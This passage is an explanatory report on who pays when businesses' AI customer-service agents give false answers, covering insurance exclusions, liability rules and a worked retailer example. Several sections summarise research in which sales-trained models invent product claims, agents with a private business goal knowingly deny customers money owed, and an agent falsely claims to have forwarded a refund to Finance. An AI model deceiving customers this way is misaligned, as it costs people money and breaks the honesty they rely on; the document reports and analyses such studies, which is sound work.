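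The exclusions make little difference to a refund dispute, since general liability policies rarely covered pure economic loss anyway. They matter much more if the chatbot defames a competitor. If its policy contains either of the first two exclusions, the shop would probably have to pay its own legal fees and any damages.

Customers' financial losses more naturally fall under *errors and omissions* insurance, which covers mistakes in a business's professional work. Daniel Woods, a researcher at the insurer Coalition, says in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* that businesses may be able to claim under it for some incorrect chatbot answers. But a furniture shop may not have such a policy, and many policies exclude money owed under a contract. In 2025 the insurer Berkley also introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for this type of insurance and two others.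 The exclusion applies to content and communications that a business generates with AI, which describes a chatbot's answers well.

It is unclear how many businesses have lost cover. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators to approve the three exclusions. She expects rapid adoption, though she thinks some insurers will charge extra for the risk instead. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions, argues that without them insurers might refuse to cover some businesses at all. Policies that don't mention AI may still cover it. McMullin knows of no leading case on how courts will read the new wording.

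### Insurance for AI errors

Some insurers now sell separate cover for AI mistakes, usually after testing the software. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, wrote a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 and arranges insurance for companies that meet it. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often require companies to take certain steps before certification.

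ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to obtain a policy based on the AIUC-1 standard. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, including scenarios modelled on real hallucinations. ElevenLabs cites an agent giving a customer wrong information as an example of what businesses can now insure against, but its announcement doesn't mention the policy's price, limits or exclusions. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the policy covers agents deployed by ElevenLabs' customers.

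Intercom has the same certification, which it says requires outside audits and quarterly tests in which examiners try to make the software fail across more than a thousand scenarios. The company presents this as independent evidence that Fin is safe and reliable. But Intercom's announcement includes no offer of insurance for the sofa shop, and the certificate doesn't change the contract.

Another kind of policy pays when an AI system performs worse than expected. The Canadian start-up Armilla launched one in 2025 with insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla first assesses how well a system performs, and the policy covers legal claims if performance later falls well below that level, for instance from 95% correct answers to 85%. A single false answer like the one Jake Moffatt received would not be enough to trigger a payout.

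Tests of a supplier's platform also provide little evidence about how an agent will perform for a particular shop. Fin could pass every general test for hallucinations and still misdescribe the shop's clearance policy, because the testers have never seen it. ElevenLabs estimates that agents built on its platform are up to 75% of the way to certification, and its customers can have their own agents tested for the rest. One customer, whose agent answers property enquiries, finished in four weeks. If the sofa shop had its agent tested, the useful questions would be those about its own returns policy.

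## Whether liability makes businesses check what their AI agents say

An insurer may require tests before it covers an AI agent, but a business without such a policy decides for itself how much to check. Verification means comparing the agent's statements with reliable records before or after customers see them. A business that cares only about profit will pay for verification when it costs less than the liability it avoids, and that depends heavily on how many misled customers make claims.

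### Two liability rules and their effect on care

Economists usually study this trade-off with examples such as drivers and cyclists. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compared the two main rules by how well they encourage people to reduce accidents. Under strict liability, people who cause harm pay for it however careful they were, while under negligence they pay only if they took less care than a court requires.

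The best level of care minimizes the total cost to society, which is the cost of care plus the expected harm from accidents. In an example from Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), an accident costs the victim 100 and happens 15% of the time if nobody takes care, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the risk to 10%, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and cuts the risk to 8%, for a total of 14. Moderate care is best, although high care would prevent more accidents. By the same logic, a shop shouldn't spend without limit to remove its chatbot's last few errors.

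Strict liability and negligence both lead to moderate care in this example. Under strict liability, the business bears both the cost of care and the expected harm, so it picks the level of care that minimises the total. Under negligence, if courts require moderate care, the business can spend 3 on care and owe nothing, or spend nothing and expect to pay 15.

Negligence is harder for courts to apply, though, because a judge has to know what the precautions would have cost and prevented, while under strict liability the judge only has to measure the harm. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, notes that when courts make mistakes about precautions, businesses may take too much care to avoid being found negligent. Courts have little experience judging how much testing is enough for a language model, and the tribunal in *Moffatt* heard no evidence about it.

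Negligence and strict liability also differ in how much they discourage businesses from using AI agents at all. A business that has taken enough care to avoid a finding of negligence can ignore the harm its agents still cause, so it may use them where human staff would be better for everyone. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for that harm.

Courts are unlikely to introduce strict liability in tort for chatbots, because they generally reserve it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, and a shop's chatbot is neither. Shavell (2018) describes this restriction in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* and thinks it is a mistake to require that the activity be uncommon. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) nevertheless treats strict liability as a workable option for AI, because it may be impossible to identify anyone's fault. For a business's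 own customers, the law is often close to strict liability already, since contract claims and rescission don't require fault.

### A retailer with a million conversations

A hypothetical retailer has an AI agent that handles 1,000,000 conversations a year. The agent makes a materially false statement in 1% of them, and each false statement costs the customer $200. For $400,000 a year, the retailer could buy verification that would remove 80% of these errors. Only 5% of the misled customers bring a claim, and all of them succeed unless the retailer can show it took reasonable care.

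| | Without verification | With verification | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Customers' losses | $2,000,000 | $400,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Retailer pays under strict liability | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Retailer pays under negligence | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

Verification would cost the retailer $400,000 and save customers $1.6 million. But it would reduce the damages the retailer pays by only $80,000 under strict liability or $100,000 under negligence, so the retailer doesn't verify. The saving is slightly larger under negligence because a retailer that verifies owes nothing, even for the 2,000 errors that verification misses.

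The break-even claim rate is 25% under strict liability ($400,000 out of $1.6 million) and 20% under negligence ($400,000 out of the full $2 million). Real claim rates are probably far lower for losses this small, because many customers never discover that the answer was false, others have no copy of the chat, and most won't spend an evening filling out a form to recover $200.

Avoiding claims also saves the retailer the cost of handling them, which offsets part of the remaining cost of verification. If each claim cost $800 in staff time and legal fees on top of compensation, avoiding 400 claims would save $400,000, and verification would just break even under strict liability. The risk of a bad review or news story also gives a business a reason to verify, as BMW Toronto found.

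The example treats the $200 as a real loss, such as a wasted journey or a product the buyer can't use. If the money instead moves from the customer to the retailer, verification saves society less, although the transfer is still unfair to the customer.

Now suppose the AI agent saves the retailer $600,000 a year compared with human staff who make no costly mistakes. Even with verification, the agent costs society $800,000 a year, with $400,000 spent on checks and $400,000 in remaining losses. If every victim claimed, the retailer would pay all of this under strict liability, so it would keep its staff. Under negligence, it would pay only for the checks and gain $200,000 by using the agent. If only 5% of victims claim, the retailer does best under either rule by using the agent without checks. It then gains $500,000, while its customers lose $1.9 million after compensation.

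### Multiples, collective actions and fines

When some victims never claim, the usual economic remedy is to raise the damages for those who succeed. Shavell shows that if a business pays for only a fraction q of the harm it causes, multiplying damages by 1/q restores the right incentive. With a 5% claim rate the multiple is 20, so each successful claimant would receive $4,000 instead of $200. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award such extra damages only where the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability. A business has such a chance when its AI agent's false answers go undetected.

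A smaller multiple would be enough to change this retailer's decision. Five times the loss, or $1,000 per claim, brings its saving to $400,000 under strict liability, and four times the loss does so under negligence. Triple damages would not be enough under either rule. *Deterrence and Damages*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues more generally that the full multiple is almost never necessary, because other remedies can deter equally well, often with smaller sums. But the full multiple also gives the retailer the right incentives in other decisions, such as whether to use an AI agent at all.

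Judges would have trouble choosing the multiplier. If they assumed that 5% of victims would claim and multiplied damages by 20, but half claimed, the retailer would pay ten times the harm it caused and might withdraw a useful service. An award of $4,000 for a $200 loss would itself attract more claimants, some of them dishonest.

Collective actions raise the claim rate directly. If a collective action recovered every customer's loss in about one year out of five, the average rate would reach 25%. Such actions are harder to bring when the AI's wording varies, as in AI sales calls, but the variation matters less when a chatbot has repeatedly misdescribed a single policy.

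Fines don't require victims to come forward. A British regulator could fine a retailer with a turnover of $100 million up to about $10 million. If verification removed the risk of such a fine, a 3.2% annual chance of one would close the gap under strict liability. Regulators also have an advantage in finding the errors. Shavell observes that private claims work well when victims know what caused the harm, but that regulation may work better when finding the cause takes an investigation. He also cites estimates that running the liability system costs at least a dollar for every dollar that victims receive.

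A retailer's weak incentives to prevent errors can weaken its supplier's as well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's framework to the whole chain of companies behind an AI agent and warns that any company not exposed to the loss will invest too little in preventing it. A retailer could pay its supplier for more reliable search software, but if eliminating every error would save it at most $100,000, it won't pay more than that, even if the supplier could provide the software cheaply.

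### Cheaper ways to avoid claims

Raising liability won't necessarily make answers more accurate, because a business can also reduce its liability by telling customers less. If the retailer's AI agent gave only answers like "Returns are subject to our policy," which is never false, customers would lose no money to false answers, but they would no longer get correct ones either. If this cost each of the other 990,000 customers $2 in wasted time, the total would be $1.98 million, almost as much as the errors had cost. Similarly, Aesthetify's filter also stopped the chatbot from giving true answers about specialists.

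Disclaimers cost even less. A warning may discourage customers from claiming even where it has little legal effect, but it does not change the error rate. If a warning cut the claim rate from 5% to 2%, the retailer's saving from verification under strict liability would fall from $80,000 to $32,000. Courts can counter this by giving general warnings little weight when the business could have checked the answer more easily than the customer.

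A business may also decide not to keep records of its AI agent's conversations. Logs help it find mistakes, but they also help claimants prove what the agent told them and that managers knew about earlier complaints. Deleting logs especially weakens negligence and fraud claims. *Acting with AI* (2026), which bases liability on how a person and an AI system worked together, concedes that strict liability compensates victims better when evidence of the interaction is unavailable. Courts could presume that a customer's account of the chat is correct if the business chose not to keep a copy. This rule would need a time limit, because privacy law gives businesses a legitimate reason to delete old conversations.

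The hardest problem arises when false answers are profitable. Suppose one in ten of the retailer's false answers earns it $100 in profit from a sale it would otherwise have lost. Removing 80% of the errors would then cost it $80,000 in profit, cancelling everything it would save under strict liability.

### Models trained to win customers

An AI agent can make false statements even if nobody tells it to lie. A business could adjust the agent to sell more without checking why the new version sells better. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training models for sales makes them less truthful.

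The researchers used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and descriptions of real electronic goods from Amazon. A model wrote competing sales pitches for the same product, and GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers with different personalities who chose between the pitches. In one method, the researchers trained the seller model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In the other, they also trained it to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. They then tested the models on 1,024 new products and had GPT-4o look for claims that misrepresented the product description.

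| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, customers' thoughts as well | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, customers' thoughts as well | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

In one example, the untrained model did not mention a watch case's material, but after the second type of training it advertised "soft and flexible silicone", which was not in the product description. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. The models made the misleading claims even though the researchers had instructed them to be truthful.

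The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches. Even that small rise is uncertain, because the researchers ran their check three times, and in two of the runs the trained and untrained Llama models had the same rate. Qwen became more misleading but hardly sold more, so its results don't show that deception increased sales.

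The evidence was somewhat stronger with a second set of simulated customers, described by age, income and similar facts. With the second training method, Llama's rate of misleading pitches rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, with an increase in all three runs. For a retailer sending a million pitches, that would mean about 11,000 more misleading ones. But the simulated customers couldn't examine or return the product, and El and Zou acknowledge that real customers might punish invented details. The models were also small even by 2025 standards.

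*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a larger study, examined the opposite incentive, to deny customers money the business owes them. It tested eighteen models in eight kinds of customer service, including refunds and insurance claims. To distinguish deception from simple hallucination, the researchers first asked each model a neutral question to confirm that it could work out what the customer was owed. They then gave it a private business goal that favoured refusing, without telling it to lie, and counted false claims in the conversation that followed.

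Some models rarely made false claims under this pressure, while others did so in several of the eight areas. An explicit instruction to deceive raised the rate substantially for most models. Training models on the results to be honest reduced deception, but training them with rewards that favoured the business did not increase it beyond noise. The second result counts against a general rule that commercial training makes models lie. A business still can't assume that its own model is reliable, but it can find out fairly cheaply by running similar tests.

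### Error rates in practice

The example's 1% error rate is an assumption, and published rates vary widely. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) tested 18 combinations of models and supporting software on 230 financial questions. The share of responses with at least one hallucinated claim ranged from 0.9%, for GPT-6 Astra, to 47.0%. At most 2.38% of any combination's claims were hallucinated, but long answers contain many claims, so a customer may still often receive an answer containing a false one. These figures leave out some kinds of error, and many of the false claims they include would not cost anyone $200.

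Connecting a model to the right documents helps, but it doesn't prevent all errors. *K-FinHallu* (2026) describes a field test of a Korean financial service whose chatbot retrieved documents before answering. Human assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 responses as errors of some kind. Experts examined 434 of these and confirmed 224 as hallucinations, which suggests a rate of about 21.9% across all responses.

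An AI agent can also make a true statement that isn't based on the business's records. In *AgenticFinBench*, about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's claims were true but not supported by anything it had retrieved. A shop's chatbot that recalls a 30-day return period from its training will be right only until the shop introduces an exception. Businesses should therefore check both that each statement is true and that their records support it.

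### Why simple tests miss the difficult questions

Testers often check one policy at a time, but a customer's question can involve several. A buyer might ask whether she can return a damaged clearance sofa that she bought with a gift card, which involves at least three policies. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, examined 1,000 real cases from deployed chatbots and found that 47.6% involved more than one policy. The chatbots made errors about three times as often in those cases as in the others.

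The researchers then wrote 900 questions for 30 invented companies, with each question involving several policies. Five models failed 2% to 4% of tests on a single rule, but 16% to 49% of the questions that combined the same rules. Across nine models, the average error rate on combined questions was 33.1%. Not all of these errors were false statements, since some involved withholding information the customer should have received. Newer models may also do better. But a business that tests only one rule at a time could greatly overestimate its AI agent's reliability before launching it.

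Some questions have no correct answer to test against. *DRIP-R* (2026) gave models ambiguous retail policies and found that their decisions depended partly on the personality they were assigned. Agents told to be very helpful refused far fewer requests than those told to be direct. A retailer with an ambiguous policy needs to rewrite it before testing the chatbot.

Tests should cover what the agent tells customers as well as what it does. An agent can issue the right refund but misstate the refund rule, and the customer may rely on that misstatement next time. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) therefore scores an agent's actions and its statements about policy separately.

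### Filters, approvals and audits

A filter checks each answer before the customer sees it. The simplest kind blocks certain words, while a more flexible one uses a second model to compare the draft with the records. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' work, includes rules for a refund agent. The agent must look up the order, read the policy for that item, confirm that the customer is eligible before moving money, and tell the customer only what those steps support. A filter can use the system's records to check whether the agent followed each rule. A second model may still miss the same errors as the first, so a business has to measure how many errors the filter catches. The 80% in the example is a guess.

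Human approval is more reliable but expensive. If an employee takes five minutes to check a conversation, at a cost of $2, checking all million would cost $2 million, as much as the errors do. Having employees approve only refunds, special prices and other commitments would cost $40,000 if these arise in 2% of conversations. If half of the customers' losses came from such commitments and the employees caught nearly all the errors, the retailer would pay almost $50,000 less in claims under strict liability, even if only 5% of victims claimed. It would therefore have a reason to check commitments without any change in the law.

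The business has to build the approval step into its software, because an instruction to the agent may not be enough. In tests by Liu and colleagues, seven of the nine models did worst on questions that required them to complete a step before answering. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task in which a customer demands a refund that needs the finance department's approval. An agent fails if it promises the refund or falsely claims to have passed the request to Finance. The second mistake could leave the customer waiting weeks for a decision that nobody has been asked to make.

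Audits of past conversations cost little. If 1% of conversations contain an error, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, and reviewing the sample at $2 per conversation costs $600. For a problem that affects one conversation in a thousand, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000. A shop worried about a particular policy would do better to start with conversations that contain the relevant words. An audit limits how long a mistake can continue, but it helps customers the agent has already misled only if the business contacts them.

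### A duty of care that ignores intentions

Other proposals would change what claimants have to prove. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that rules based on intention will let businesses escape liability by using software without intentions. Besides their presumption that programs intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions, they propose an objective test in which courts would ask whether the people who designed and used the program acted reasonably, where the law would normally require a guilty state of mind. They argue that a business should not owe a lower duty of care because it replaced a person with an AI agent. If the law requires more than reasonable care from a human, as it does from some financial advisers, the same standard should apply.

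One approach to false statements about people compares a language model to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist. The model's designers would have to choose training data carefully, install filters, test the system and keep updating it. A warning would not excuse a poor design. Under this approach, Mark Walters would not have had to prove actual malice against OpenAI, though he might still have lost on other grounds.

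One objection is that companies will restrict what their models discuss if they are liable for careless mistakes. American law requires public figures suing for defamation to prove actual malice, partly to keep human speakers from censoring themselves in this way. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program has no liberty to protect and can't be intimidated. As for readers, they point out that the law doesn't protect a malicious speaker just because people want to listen. This doesn't fully answer an objection about careless errors, and readers do lose something if a model refuses to discuss politicians. The objection is much weaker for a shop, whose customers don't need its chatbot to discuss public figures.

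*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes keeping the concept of intention but having courts consider a list of factors before treating an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Like Ayres and Balkin, Gervais and Nay don't think this requires making software a legal person. Their approach is more flexible, but businesses would find it harder to predict. Neither proposal helps the customer who lost $200 much, because she still has to notice the error and decide a claim is worth the trouble.

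### Penalising the false statement itself

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) suggests a standard under which AI systems must avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where it should have been feasible for an AI system to recognise this. Nobody would have to prove harm, reliance or intention. The acceptable likelihood of falsehood could vary with the subject and fall as the technology improves.

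They chose truthfulness over honesty, which would only require a system to state what it believes. It is hard to establish what a language model believes, if it believes anything, and a developer could satisfy an honesty rule by training a model to believe convenient falsehoods. Checking a statement against the facts avoids both problems.

The sofa shop's answer would probably violate the standard, because the software had access to the page stating that clearance sales were final. If the shop had uploaded an outdated page, the software would have lacked the correct information, but the shop could still be responsible for supplying the wrong page.

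Evans and colleagues describe two kinds of institution that could apply the standard. Certifiers would test systems before launch, and adjudicators would judge recorded statements afterwards. Suppose an adjudicator examined a random 1% of the retailer's conversations each year. It would find about 100 false answers without verification and 20 with it. At a penalty of $5,000 per false answer, verification would save the retailer $400,000 a year, enough to cover the cost of verification even if no customer made a claim. Adjudicators would need complete logs, so the law would have to require the retailer to keep them.

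They argue that society can reasonably ask more of AI systems than of people, who have a stronger claim to privacy and free speech. Chatbot conversations are routinely recorded, for example, but it would be intolerable to record everything a person says. They also doubt that competition alone will make AI systems truthful enough, because customers can't detect every falsehood and some of the benefit of a trustworthy system goes to people who didn't pay for it.

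One drawback is that accurate systems encourage people to stop checking. If the retailer's customers came to trust its AI agent so much that each remaining error cost them $1,000 instead of $200, the 2,000 errors left after verification would cost them as much in total as the original 10,000. Evans and colleagues recognise this risk and recommend extra precautions where a mistake would be very harmful, such as confirming the answer elsewhere.

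Their greatest concern is that a government or another powerful group could take over the institutions that decide what is true and use them for censorship. They suggest having several independent bodies, basing decisions on evidence instead of precedent, and letting AI systems express unorthodox views with suitable caveats. The danger seems serious enough to outweigh the benefits of a binding standard in politics or disputed science. The danger is much smaller for shops and airlines, where an adjudicator would mostly compare a chatbot's answer with the company's own published terms.

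The standard could also burden careful businesses while others ignored it. A large airline could afford certification more easily than a small shop, and a dishonest seller could run its AI agent from another country or present it as a human. Evans and colleagues suggest that app stores and similar platforms could admit only certified systems. A shop that sells through such a platform would then have to pass the test to keep its customers, even if none of them had ever made a claim against it.
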